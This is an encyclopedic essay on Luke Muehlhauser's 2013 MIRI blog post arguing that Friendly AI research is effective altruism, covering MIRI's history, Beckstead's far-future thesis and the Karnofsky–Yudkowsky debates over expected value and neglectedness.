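# Luke Muehlhauser's "Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism" (2013)

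## MIRI and the effective altruists in 2013

"Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism" is a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, dated 5 June 2013, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Muehlhauser was then executive director of MIRI, a small research charity in Berkeley, California. The main text is about 1,100 words long and has nine notes, several of them long. Muehlhauser argues that research on making a future, very powerful AI safe may be among the most efficient ways to do good. In MIRI's July newsletter, Muehlhauser (2013) described the argument as a "bare-bones version" that MIRI and others could elaborate and criticise.

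Several terms recur in this debate. Machine superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in practically every field. Friendly AI was MIRI's name for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as the system changes itself. Friendly AI research is the mostly mathematical work that MIRI thought anyone would need to do before designing one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with one chance in a hundred of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, the same as a grant certain to save ten.

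### Effective altruism as it stood

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources, and the movement around that project. The movement was young in 2013, and the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill tell its history in their introduction to Carey's *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (2015). Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell after quitting a hedge fund, and it had been investigating the effectiveness of charities since 2007. In 2009 Toby Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in Oxford, for people willing to give away a significant share of their income. Ord had pledged everything he earned above $18,000 a year. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours followed in February 2011. The label "effective altruism" became official in December 2011, with the founding of the Centre for Effective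 Altruism, and spread widely after Singer's TED talk went online in May 2013, a few weeks before Muehlhauser's post.

Singer and MacAskill also count LessWrong among the roots of effective altruism. It was an online community devoted to correcting errors in human reasoning, and its members had been discussing how to do more good since 2006. MIRI ran LessWrong, so MIRI's community and the effective altruists had overlapped from the start, and by 2013 much effective altruist argument was already taking place on MIRI's own forum.

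They did differ in what they counted as a good bet. GiveWell recommended charities running programmes that researchers had studied rigorously and repeatedly, such as handing out bed nets against malaria, and nobody can run a trial on superintelligence. Muehlhauser conceded in the post that comparing nets with cash transfers was hard enough, and that evaluating an attempt to shape the far future was harder still. But in a note he defined effective altruism broadly enough to include such attempts, as decision theory applied to philanthropy. The donor asks which gift does the most good in expectation, given what the donor cares about. (He added that real donors can't write down all their values and probabilities and compute the answer, so most of the movement's research concerns what to do instead.) On that definition, strong evidence helps donors estimate how much good a gift will do, but a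 gift can qualify without it.

### The Singularity Institute and its new director

MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. According to Muehlhauser's post, its founding premise was that the creation of Friendly AI could prove "a particularly efficient way to do as much good as possible". This account deserves some caution, because Muehlhauser joined the institute in 2011 and was using the vocabulary of 2013 to describe a decision made eleven years before effective altruism had an official name. But the description has some basis. In June 2010, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that people in this circle thought critically about how to do as much good as possible and that their values overlapped strongly with GiveWell's. He also thought AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but he didn't think the institute was a strong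 opportunity for a donor. Nick Beckstead, the philosopher whose doctoral dissertation would later supply the foundation of Muehlhauser's argument, debated him in the comments.

Muehlhauser became the Singularity Institute's executive director within nine months of his first contact with it. He recounted how this happened in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, which he recorded soon after his appointment. While living in Los Angeles, he had assumed he wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, until a volunteer named Louie Helm talked him into it over Skype. He moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011 and, as an intern, spent more than a hundred hours working with the staff on the institute's first strategic plan. The institute hired him as a researcher that September and made him executive director in November. The position was open because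 the institute's president, Michael Vassar, was leaving the payroll to start a personalised medicine company.

Muehlhauser took over an organisation that wanted to reach people who thought about charity the way GiveWell did. Its year-end appeal, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), included a plan to publish a well-researched case for existential risk reduction as "optimal philanthropy", another name for effective altruism. The idea behind the June 2013 post was at least eighteen months old when he wrote it.

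### Karnofsky's critique and the reforms

GiveWell's readers kept asking it to evaluate the institute. In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained in a long essay on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Half of the essay criticises the institute's technical ideas about AI. The other half asks whether it was the kind of organisation people should fund. Karnofsky thought that question mattered more here than for an ordinary charity, because the institute was not repeating activities that had worked before.

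Karnofsky complained that the institute had few impressive endorsements for such important claims. Supporters pointed to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement on record from either that agreed with the institute's particular views, and from hearing them speak he suspected that they disagreed. He also thought the institute avoided feedback. Staff had passed up chances to test themselves by aiming for objectively impressive achievements, and the goals they had committed to were either basic ("design a new website") or vague ("publish more papers"). Many of them appeared to believe, on what he considered poor evidence, that they were unusually rational. Most of their time seemed to go to things other than AI theory. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080, and Karnofsky had seen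 no satisfactory public account of it.

He concluded that, given the institute's finances at the time, withholding money was probably better for its mission than donating. But he called the reduction of global catastrophic risks a relatively high-potential cause and planned to investigate it further, which left open the possibility that he would support a better organisation, or this one if it improved.

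Muehlhauser had read the essay in draft, and Karnofsky printed his reaction at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this response significantly in the institute's favour.

In a comment on the essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a working donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a list of the research problems it was working on and proper tracking of project costs. Staff kept work logs. The institute had also consolidated its bank accounts, which three or four people checked regularly. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. This is a director's account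 of his own work, and much of it describes routine administration at any charity. Muehlhauser himself wrote that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

The argument in the comments is perhaps better evidence of a change than the list is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and best-known researcher, argued that the improvements could not have happened if funding had stayed at the level of previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, replying that most of the changes had cost very little and came straight out of a *Dummies* guide to running nonprofits. He had no management experience and had simply read what experts advised and asked people who had solved the same problems. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He also admitted that as an intern in 2011 he had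 felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

The reforms addressed some of the complaints better than others, and Muehlhauser responded to the rest in July 2012 in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He granted that Karnofsky was generally right about endorsements, and said the institute hadn't tried very hard to get them. He agreed in principle about feedback, but thought commercial products would distract from the mission, and pointed out that research on events thirty years away can't be tested quickly. By then the institute had won court judgments ordering two former employees to repay everything they had stolen, but it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

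Muehlhauser defended the time spent on things other than theory, saying the institute had deliberately built a movement first. He argued that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of very able mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute needed a movement to get either. That movement-building included LessWrong, the annual Singularity Summit conference, and even Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which Muehlhauser had earlier credited with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the summer 2011 drive.

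### From movement-building to mathematics

By spring 2013 the institute considered that phase largely over. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) announced that it would now do only research, having previously also run rationality training and the Summit. It had spun the training out into a separate group, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had acquired the Summit. The new name came with these changes. MIRI also planned to do less public outreach, partly because more prestigious institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing it.

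MIRI's research gave priority to the parts of Friendly AI that it could state as mathematics. Nobody yet knew how to state some of the open questions precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values. One problem that was already well-posed was the "Löbian obstacle". An AI that relies on formal proof runs into trouble when it tries to prove that a successor using the same rules of proof can be trusted. MIRI favored clear problems like this partly because a mathematician can work on them without first accepting MIRI's views about the future. Within hours of MIRI posting one draft result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on it. The work was also cheap to try. MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, had four participants, and it expected further small workshops to cost about $5,000 each.

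Karnofsky had complained of a gap between MIRI's goals and its activities, and this plan narrowed it. MIRI credited the shift to three months of planning with input from more than twenty outside advisers, and did not present it as a response to Karnofsky.

Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or something equivalent to it, building Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less sure that this was wise and hoped it would be unnecessary. When they updated MIRI's bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on wording under which MIRI would build such a system only "as necessary". The June post therefore argues that humanity in general should create Friendly AI, and a reader could accept the whole argument and still doubt that MIRI was the right place to donate.

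### Summer 2013

About a month after the post appeared, more than 60 effective altruists met in Oakland for the Effective Altruism Summit. Leverage Research, which worked on growing the movement, organised and hosted it. The groups that attended or presented included GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, MIRI and an animal charity evaluator.

Muehlhauser wrote up his impressions on 8 July in a second post, "Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism". It sorts the movement's work into four areas, roughly in order of how large and visible each looked to him at the time. Poverty reduction came first, with GiveWell and the groups that collected giving pledges. Next was "meta" effective altruism, which is work that helps other altruists do more good, such as the career advice of 80,000 Hours. MIRI appeared under the far future, alongside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Animal suffering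 came last, with a single organisation. He left out environmentalism because he knew of few effective altruists who had chosen it after looking closely at the other four.

In his June post, Muehlhauser argued that one kind of work might be worth more than nearly everything else. In the July post, he surveyed the areas effective altruists worked on. He reported without rebuttal the view of Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano that people who care about the far future might still do best by working on nearer goals such as poverty. He ended by asking effective altruists to "go out of their way" to cooperate, whichever area they favoured.

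In the greeting that opened MIRI's July newsletter, Muehlhauser cited the June post for the claim about MIRI's founding premise and "Four Focus Areas" for the importance of cooperation. He then asked for donations, which a group of backers would match up to a total of $200,000. The June post therefore both invited debate and formed part of a fundraising appeal by the charity whose field it favoured.

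Carey reprinted "Four Focus Areas" in the 2015 handbook, in the part on choosing a cause, and Singer and MacAskill's introduction presents it as a summary of the causes effective altruists tend to focus on. The handbook doesn't include the June post, but a chapter about MIRI contains a condensed version of its argument, in which Muehlhauser reused the post's opening premise and its central quotation from Beckstead. That chapter is at the back, where each organisation makes its own pitch. Beckstead, Singer and Matt Wage wrote the handbook's general case for preventing human extinction, which appears in the part on causes.

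The handbook's history of the movement describes a gradual convergence of LessWrong members, GiveWell donors and Singer's readers, and doesn't credit the June post with bringing MIRI and the effective altruists together. Conversation in person also seems to have mattered a good deal. Karnofsky kept talking to MIRI after the Summit, and that October he was still asking its leaders who did what, according to the *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making project that grew out of GiveWell. When Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed existential risk the following January, Yudkowsky said that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on the subject came from the Summit in Oakland.

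## The argument for Friendly AI research

Muehlhauser's argument starts from a thesis that Beckstead (2013) argued for in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*: what matters most is putting humanity's descendants on the best possible long-run path, or "trajectory", which could stretch over trillions of years. By descendants he means any valuable successors, whether or not they are biologically human. The thesis concerns priorities for the world as a whole, and what is best in expectation given how little anyone knows. It covers only good and bad consequences, and Beckstead leaves open how much the present generation should sacrifice for later ones and how to weigh the far future against justice or special obligations.

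### The rough future-shaping argument

Beckstead calls his reasoning the "rough future-shaping argument". Humanity may last for an extremely long time, and if so, the expected value of its future is enormous. Some things people could do now would shift that future by more than a ridiculously small amount, and making it even one millionth better in expectation would be enough. A small fraction of an enormous value is still enormous, so these shifts matter more than anything else people could achieve.

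Beckstead makes a rough estimate of how long civilisation can be expected to last. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and some stars will burn for as long as 100 trillion. He thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of lasting the billion years. If it does, he gives it at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting the full 100 trillion. This gives 1% × 1% × 100 trillion years, or 10 billion expected years of civilisation. The 1% figures are his judgment of reasonable betting odds, and he admits that any specific number is arbitrary.

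Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. A dramatic worldwide victory that made the present century go twice as well would be worth about one extra century. The two would be equal in value only if Beckstead's estimate of the future's length were a hundred times too high.

The argument also depends on present actions having lasting effects. Curing a child's blindness gives the child a better life, which is a proximate (direct, near-term) benefit. It also has ripple effects, because the child grows up to be a more productive worker and the parents have time for other things. Often such effects only speed up development along a path the world would have taken anyway. If Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, for example, someone else would have. But the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different document,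 and Americans now find it hard to change. Social scientists call this path dependence. Beckstead calls a lasting shift of this sort a trajectory change, and preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme example.

### What the argument assumes about value

Astronomy can't show that a long future is valuable. Beckstead divides history into long periods, of 100 years for instance, and makes four assumptions that let him roughly add up their value:

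- **Additionality:** a period in which people live good lives is better than a period in which nothing of value happens.
- **Period Independence:** how much a good period adds to history doesn't depend on what happens in other periods.
- **Temporal Impartiality:** a period's date makes no difference to its value.
- **Risk Neutrality:** an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

People who reject Additionality often hold a "person-affecting" view. On the strict version, creating a happy person isn't good in itself, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed. Extinction would then be bad only for people alive at the time, which Beckstead finds very implausible. A moderate version, on which "extra" people count for somewhat less, hardly weakens his conclusion, because the number at stake is still enormous after a modest discount. In a July 2013 interview,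 *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser said he often met this objection and usually answered it with the "block universe" of physics, in which future people exist in the same way as present people. Beckstead replied that this undermines only views that privilege people alive now, and perhaps not even a rough, everyday version of those.

Someone might reject Period Independence by holding that each additional good century adds less value than the last. In Beckstead's test case, world leaders decide to pay for an asteroid defence, mostly for the sake of future generations, and then learn that a large and very happy civilisation once lived in an unreachable region of space. If extra good has diminishing value, the discovery makes the defence less worthwhile, which seems unreasonable.

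Risk Neutrality is harder to defend, but Beckstead's case depends on it. Any single project will very probably do very little for the long-run future, so he has to rely on small chances of huge gains. But the simplest assumptions that support his thesis also imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He calls this fanaticism, admits that he has no solution, and recommends that people go on using their inconsistent principles "tastefully". He isn't very confident in the thesis, but thinks it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence. He also told Muehlhauser that, because of moral uncertainty, someone who mostly believes the thesis might still be right not to devote too much effort to it.

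Muehlhauser accepted the thesis and noted that it assumes risk neutrality. He added that it doesn't require belief in objective moral truths, since someone who treats moral intuitions as evidence about their own values can make the same argument. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, later derived a similar thesis from a much broader set of views.

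### Why existential risk need not come first

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn a sharper conclusion from similar premises: altruists should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Beckstead disagreed. If parents taught their children slightly better values and the improvement persisted, the whole future might be a thousandth better even if humanity's chance of survival stayed the same. Preventing a catastrophe would do more good than that, but the smaller change might be much easier to bring about. (Much later, Forethought's *Better Futures* argued that improving the future we get if we survive has roughly the same priority as surviving.)

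Muehlhauser included this qualification in his post on MIRI's blog, along with another in favor of ordinary charity. Solving India's iodine deficiency might produce thousands of extra world-class thinkers two generations later, and they might help humanity through a dangerous century. He didn't think this likely and offered it only as an illustration.

Beckstead made a similar calculation about faster development. Suppose there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next 100 years, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. If faster development got humanity through this period in 99 years, the chance of the initial war might fall by a hundredth. The risk of extinction would then fall by one in 100 million, which is worth 100 expected years of civilisation. Beckstead accepted that someone else could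 produce a calculation with the opposite sign, but he thought it unlikely that all such effects cancel out. A donor could therefore accept his thesis without knowing whether to fund asteroid tracking, schools or iodised salt.

### How AI enters the argument

Muehlhauser thought machine superintelligence was probably inevitable, unless a global catastrophe stopped scientific progress first. A superintelligence might be so effective that it would override every other trend, and the future would then depend on the values people had built into it, deliberately or by accident. If so, almost the only way people today can influence the far future is by influencing how superintelligence develops.

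Muehlhauser compared the situation to launching a probe to colonise distant solar systems before the expansion of the universe carries them permanently out of reach. Nothing people do on Earth would make a difference to those systems unless it affected the probe's contents.

The comparison works only if nobody can correct the probe after launch. If people could keep adjusting a superintelligence's values, later events would matter too. A good school on Earth could also matter a great deal if its pupils later wrote the probe's software. Muehlhauser (2013) accepted this last point about AI in *Greetings from the Executive Director*, the July newsletter, where he wrote that spreading rationality and effective altruism would probably play a role because they influence the context in which people build powerful AIs. So technical research isn't the only way to affect superintelligence, even if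 everything else does pass through superintelligence.

### The five-step version

Beckstead privately suggested a more formal version of the argument, and Muehlhauser printed it in a note, saying that Beckstead didn't necessarily endorse it. In paraphrase:

1. To a first approximation, only the future of humanity matters.
2. That future is far more sensitive to how machine intelligence develops than to anything else.
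3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of doing Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser wrote that step 3 follows informally from the first two, and the conclusion from steps 3 and 4. Both inferences have gaps.

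The future might depend on AI even if nobody in 2013 could do anything useful about it, just as a harvest may depend mostly on the weather, though the farmer can't change the weather and does better to buy fertiliser. The wording of step 3 partly hides this gap because it covers projects that *make* AI go better, which presupposes that they succeed. A donor chooses among projects that might succeed, achieve nothing, or do harm by helping someone build dangerous AI sooner. Vinding makes a related point in *Thoughts on AI pause*, that even if AI will dominate the future, the most promising thing to work on need not be technical safety or AI governance.

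Another problem with the conclusion is that "most promising" describes Friendly AI research as a whole, while a donor needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve. If everyone able to do the research already had a salary, more money might achieve very little, and a less promising field with an unfunded researcher would be the better choice. MIRI had already met this difficulty with research on AI strategy, the study of how AI will develop and which interventions would help. In its plan for 2013, MIRI valued good strategy research but found it hard to buy because so few people could do it.

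### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, since Muehlhauser gave none in the post. Suppose the future holds 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion) if it goes well and none if it goes badly. A donor with $1 million has three options.

| Use of $1 million | Effect | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI research | Raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 in a million | 10 billion |
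| AI strategy research | Raises the chance of a good outcome by 3 in a million | 30 billion |
| Bed nets | Saves 200 lives directly | 200 |

Friendly AI research saves 50 million times as many expected lives as bed nets. If its effect on the chance of a good outcome were a million times smaller, it would still save 10,000 expected lives. The two would be equal only if the research raised that chance by one in 50 trillion. The first three steps of the argument are enough to rank both AI projects far above bed nets, provided the projects have some good effect on AI.

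But those steps don't help the donor choose between the AI projects. With these numbers, strategy research yields 20 billion more expected lives than Friendly AI research. If the two probabilities were swapped, Friendly AI research would lead by the same amount. Only step 4 settles the choice, and here it depends on whether a grant changes the odds by one in a million or three in a million, which nobody knew how to measure.

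The table also leaves out the ripple effects of bed nets. If the nets raised the chance of a good outcome by even one in 10 million, they would be worth a billion expected lives, and the 200 lives they save directly would be negligible by comparison. Muehlhauser's claim about superintelligence partly justifies this omission. If nearly all influence on the future passes through AI, a donor can ignore the ripple effects unless those effects reach the people who build AI.

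### What the post leaves out

Effective altruists usually judge a cause by its importance, its tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and its neglectedness (how few resources it already has). Muehlhauser argued almost entirely from importance. On tractability, he mentioned that Yudkowsky had begun to describe the open research problems, but he didn't argue that solving them would make AI safer. He came closest to discussing neglectedness in a footnote, where he worried that the world's elites wouldn't find the problem fashionable until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be especially hard to develop the mathematics in time. This is a reason to start early, but it doesn't show how much one more researcher would add.

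MIRI had practical reasons for choosing mathematics. It hoped that well-posed problems would attract outside mathematicians, and it believed it had a comparative advantage because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory. Those are sensible reasons for an organisation with MIRI's staff, but they don't show that the mathematics would help the world more than strategy research, which MIRI researcher Carl Shulman was going to spend nearly all of 2013 on. Muehlhauser gave two further reasons that October, in the conversation with Karnofsky that Open Philanthropy later published. He said that nobody else would start making technical progress, and that he expected some strategic insights to come only from doing Friendly AI research.

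Muehlhauser listed three "potential defeaters" of his own argument. A reader might reject Beckstead's assumptions about value, or might doubt that our influence on the far future passes almost entirely through superintelligence. Or Friendly AI research might not, at that time, be a particularly efficient way to influence superintelligence. Alternatives included strategy research, better technological forecasting, improvements to science in general, and the spread of effective altruism and rationality. Muehlhauser thought step 4 was "the most dubious part of the argument, and the least explored". Beckstead's dissertation examined the case for step 1, and a forthcoming book by Bostrom would examine much of the case for step 2, but there was no comparable work on step 4.

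Muehlhauser's disagreement with Yudkowsky about who should build Friendly AI is also relevant to step 4. If MIRI built the system, it could use its own results. But Muehlhauser noted that few people thought a non-profit was likely to build AI first. If someone else builds it, MIRI's research helps only if the builders use it, and he didn't explain in the post how that would happen. MIRI's plan to build the AI itself had been common knowledge on LessWrong, but twelve years later it was hard to document. Wei Dai, who had argued against the plan, cited the footnote as evidence of it in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*.

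### The promised follow-ups

Muehlhauser ended the post by promising that he and other effective altruists would expand the argument and examine the defeaters in future posts. They did some of this. His July interview with Beckstead covered the objections about value at length, and his last question was how anyone could learn about ripple effects like those in the iodine example. Beckstead suggested comparing causes systematically, as GiveWell had begun doing, and studying how civilisation had coped with unprecedented challenges in the past.

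Step 4 got much less attention. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists 23 analysis posts and 16 expert interviews from that year, and none appears from its title to defend step 4. A few titles are on related subjects, such as Yudkowsky's on whether slower economic growth would improve the odds of Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser's "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI". The latter belonged to a LessWrong series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, whose stated aims included clarifying the expected value of a Friendly AI team, of raising awareness and of other interventions, which is the comparison needed to support step 4. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also argued about how to compare MIRI with bed nets in an email exchange that MIRI (2014) published in February.

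In his review of the year, Muehlhauser wrote that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to find evidence that would shift the odds on one strategically relevant question by a factor of two. This helps explain why the comparison was so hard. Meanwhile, MIRI was already acting as if step 4 were true. According to its *2013 in Review*, it produced roughly as much public Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined.

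Muehlhauser partly filled this gap in April 2014 with "Why MIRI?", a short profile written for a forthcoming book on effective altruism and also posted on MIRI's blog. He kept the claims about the far future and AI, and added that Friendly AI research was "tractable, urgent, and uncrowded". He considered it tractable because there were open problems to work on, such as how an AI could keep its original goals while modifying its own code, and he reported clear conceptual progress on them. He called it urgent because AI scientists surveyed expected smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner, and mathematics of this kind often takes several decades. He called it uncrowded because perhaps fewer than five people worldwide did it full-time.

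These claims make a better case for giving the next dollar to Friendly AI research than anything in the 2013 post. But conceptual progress on a problem doesn't show that solving it will make AI safer, and a shortage of researchers isn't a reason to choose Friendly AI research over strategy research, which also had very few capable people. Muehlhauser's other reason was that failing to design a self-improving AI with desirable goals would "render humanity's other efforts moot". If he was right, someone had to solve the problem before anyone built such an AI. A donor in 2014 would still have wanted to know whether to fund that work first or the strategy research that might show how to go about it.

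## Can donors steer the far future, and does it depend on AI?

A donor choosing between Friendly AI research and strategy research has already accepted the first three steps of Muehlhauser's argument, but Karnofsky had not. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed those steps for much of a long conversation that January and continued by email over the following months. They later released the emails as a heavily edited dialogue.

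At first they used "existential risk" in different senses. Karnofsky took it to mean an event that kills everyone more or less at once, while the other two meant anything that leaves humanity drastically short of its potential. In his summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky attributes much of the first nine pages of transcript to this confusion. Once they had cleared it up, they agreed on quite a lot, though not about AI.

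### Doing good without a plan

Karnofsky began by drawing a curve of living standards and human control over the environment. The curve was flat for most of history and has shot up since the Industrial Revolution, and nobody fully understands why. He then granted, for the sake of argument, that the far future could hold an enormous number of lives and that creating them is nearly as good as saving people now. He argued that most of the people who drove the curve up were doing useful work in front of them without picturing where it would lead, and that "the track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad".

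Karnofsky also argued that ordinary good deeds might help the far future, because richer and healthier people have more freedom to notice strange problems and work on them. He had been a middle-class child in Chicago, got into Harvard on grades and test scores, and earned enough at a hedge fund to risk starting GiveWell. He thought MIRI owed its existence to the same kind of prosperity. He said Bill Gates might be working on global catastrophes if Africa had fewer health problems.

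Yudkowsky replied with a story in which the world fixes malaria, then bad governance, until the whole planet lives as well as the rich countries do. Then one night an AI undergoes an intelligence explosion, improving itself until it is far more capable than people, and by the next day it has turned the Earth into something of little value. He accepted that wealth helps a society handle odd emergencies, other things being equal, but rich countries were already neglecting this one. If he was right about AI, a donor can infer rather little about the next century from a good record over the past two. The weight the track record deserves therefore depends on step 2, the claim that the future is more sensitive to AI than to anything else.

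In the emails, Muehlhauser asked Karnofsky exactly which record he meant. Karnofsky thought that people who chose well-understood, near-term projects had done more for the future than long-range planners, but that detailed knowledge of a cause could outweigh this consideration. He was much surer that people who chose such projects had done more than those who act on little except confusion about probabilities.

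Karnofsky's firmest claim was that people should choose how to do good based on what they know. He imagined a good dentist who knows nothing about Africa but wants to spend next week on whatever would benefit it most. He would tell the dentist to spend the week working as a dentist. Similarly, he thought a financial analyst with $10,000 to give in December and no real knowledge of AI should choose a charity they can understand. He said this didn't require valuing future people less than present ones.

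Yudkowsky had instead understood him to mean that the charity saving the most lives per dollar now would also happen to be the best one for the far future. He thought this wildly unreasonable. He granted that the best charity for the far future might not be MIRI, and that its staff might never have heard of existential risk, but he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. He found the dentist version "vastly more reasonable", though not necessarily true.

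The dentist argument doesn't refute the first three steps, but it implies that most donors shouldn't act on them. It is weaker for donations of money than of time, though. Karnofsky explicitly set aside the possibility that the dentist could work that week and donate the pay to someone who does know Africa, which is the obvious option for a donor. GiveWell exists because donors can rely on other people's knowledge. In 2014 donors had no equivalent for AI that Karnofsky trusted, and he was planning to do that research himself. He expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI than like bed nets, but he didn't know which such opportunity it was and thought bed nets were better than a random guess.

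Wildeford (2013), an effective altruist then writing as Peter Hurford, had gone further two months after Muehlhauser's post. In *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, he agreed that the far future matters most by far and that people can influence it, but denied that they can do so reliably. GiveWell had checked a published estimate that deworming bought a year of healthy life for $3.41 and found five spreadsheet errors. The corrected figure was $326.43. Since estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred even where researchers had data and feedback, he saw no reason to trust guesses about AI. He also pointed out that a plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to work, has only a 35% chance of working.

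A hundredfold error wouldn't trouble Muehlhauser's argument if the future is worth billions of times more than the present. An error of sign would, because multiplying a harm by the size of the future only makes it bigger. Wildeford recommended funding projects that teach donors something and otherwise sticking to proven charities. (He later ran an AI policy institute.)

### Pascal's mugging and neglectedness

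Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for a trap in expected-value reasoning. A stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You don't believe the promise, but however small a probability you assign it, the stranger can name a reward big enough to outweigh your doubt.

Karnofsky kept meeting people who seemed to have fallen into the trap. When he explained why MIRI didn't convince him, they would answer that even a small chance was enough, or that they had no idea whether something would happen and so had to give it at least one chance in a thousand. He found this absurd, and Yudkowsky said he had been trying to talk people out of it. Beckstead's estimate of how long civilisation might last may rely slightly on similar reasoning, since it starts from the idea that any figure below 1% would be overconfident.

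These people usually referred Karnofsky to Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", which argues that reducing existential risk should come first because the future could be so large. Karnofsky objected that Bostrom reached this conclusion without discussing neglectedness. Muehlhauser's post hardly discussed it either.

He exempted Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, and asked whether neglectedness was a major part of their reasons. Muehlhauser said it was for him. Yudkowsky said that certain large risks looked very neglected, which gave extra money a lot of leverage, but that even this wouldn't be enough to justify the argument by itself. He agreed that with enough spending on existential risk, the next donation should go to something like bed nets. He had recently applied the same reasoning to MIRI, telling his Facebook followers after a successful fundraiser that the next dollar would do more at the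 Center for Applied Rationality. Yudkowsky also reread Bostrom's paper and found nothing incorrect in it, but could see why they might all now wish it had a caveat that explicit existential-risk charities aren't necessarily the best way to reduce the risk.

Yudkowsky also denied that his own case involved small probabilities, because he thought it more than 50% likely that AI would determine the outcome. This answers only part of the objection. Even if AI is very likely to determine the future, a particular donation could have a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting how it does so, and the donor has to multiply by that chance.

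Karnofsky guessed that existential risk was neglected. He thought there was "not nearly enough funding", and he would want Good Ventures, the foundation he advised, to fund work on it even if it had less money. But he wanted to check, because several times he had thought of an important idea that nobody seemed to be working on, such as asteroid risk, and then found capable people working on a better version under a different name.

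They also disagreed about what to do when two views of the world both seem plausible but one promises vastly more value. Karnofsky gave the two close to equal weight, so the promise of more value didn't automatically settle the choice. Yudkowsky tested this with an imaginary lottery ticket that pays the buyer $1 and has a one in 100,000 chance of costing someone else $1 million. Each ticket does an expected $10 of damage, but altruists who consider probability and ignore scale will buy every ticket. Karnofsky replied that the odds in this example are reliable, and that in such cases he would let scale decide. He admitted that he couldn't state this distinction as a formal rule.

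### Would faster growth help?

If prosperity makes the world safer, then bed nets and schools also help the far future, at least slightly. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky weren't sure that prosperity has this effect. Muehlhauser argued that many teams can work on AI capabilities in parallel, while Friendly AI research is more serial because each insight depends on the one before. Extra money and people would then speed up capabilities more than safety, and someone might build a superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it Friendly.

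Karnofsky thought growth was good on balance because, if more people work on protection than on destruction, faster progress leaves less time for someone dangerous to get lucky. Yudkowsky replied that societies tend to invest in protection only after a disaster, so faster progress makes the first disaster larger and leaves less time to prepare for the second. He said he felt "unsure and non-virtuous" about even considering that growth might be bad. According to MIRI's summary, he and Muehlhauser were far less confident in their view of growth than in their basic claims about AI.

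Yudkowsky eventually asked whether their different views of AI explained the whole disagreement. Karnofsky thought they might. He believed that human-level AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well if it came at all. In the emails he accepted that it might arrive within 50 years, but he was more doubtful that it would be world-shattering, because similar predictions had a poor record. He still called this a reasonable hypothesis for MIRI to specialise in. So most of the argument about track records and growth depends on step 2, and Karnofsky was moving towards MIRI's view of that step. He wrote that he now guessed they were onto something important.

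### Whether future lives count as much

Karnofsky had agreed only provisionally about the value of future lives, and late in the conversation he withdrew that agreement. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it. He very much wanted to clean off the dirt, by which he meant ending the suffering in the world today, but he thought that making the painting bigger might add value for a while and then stop adding much.

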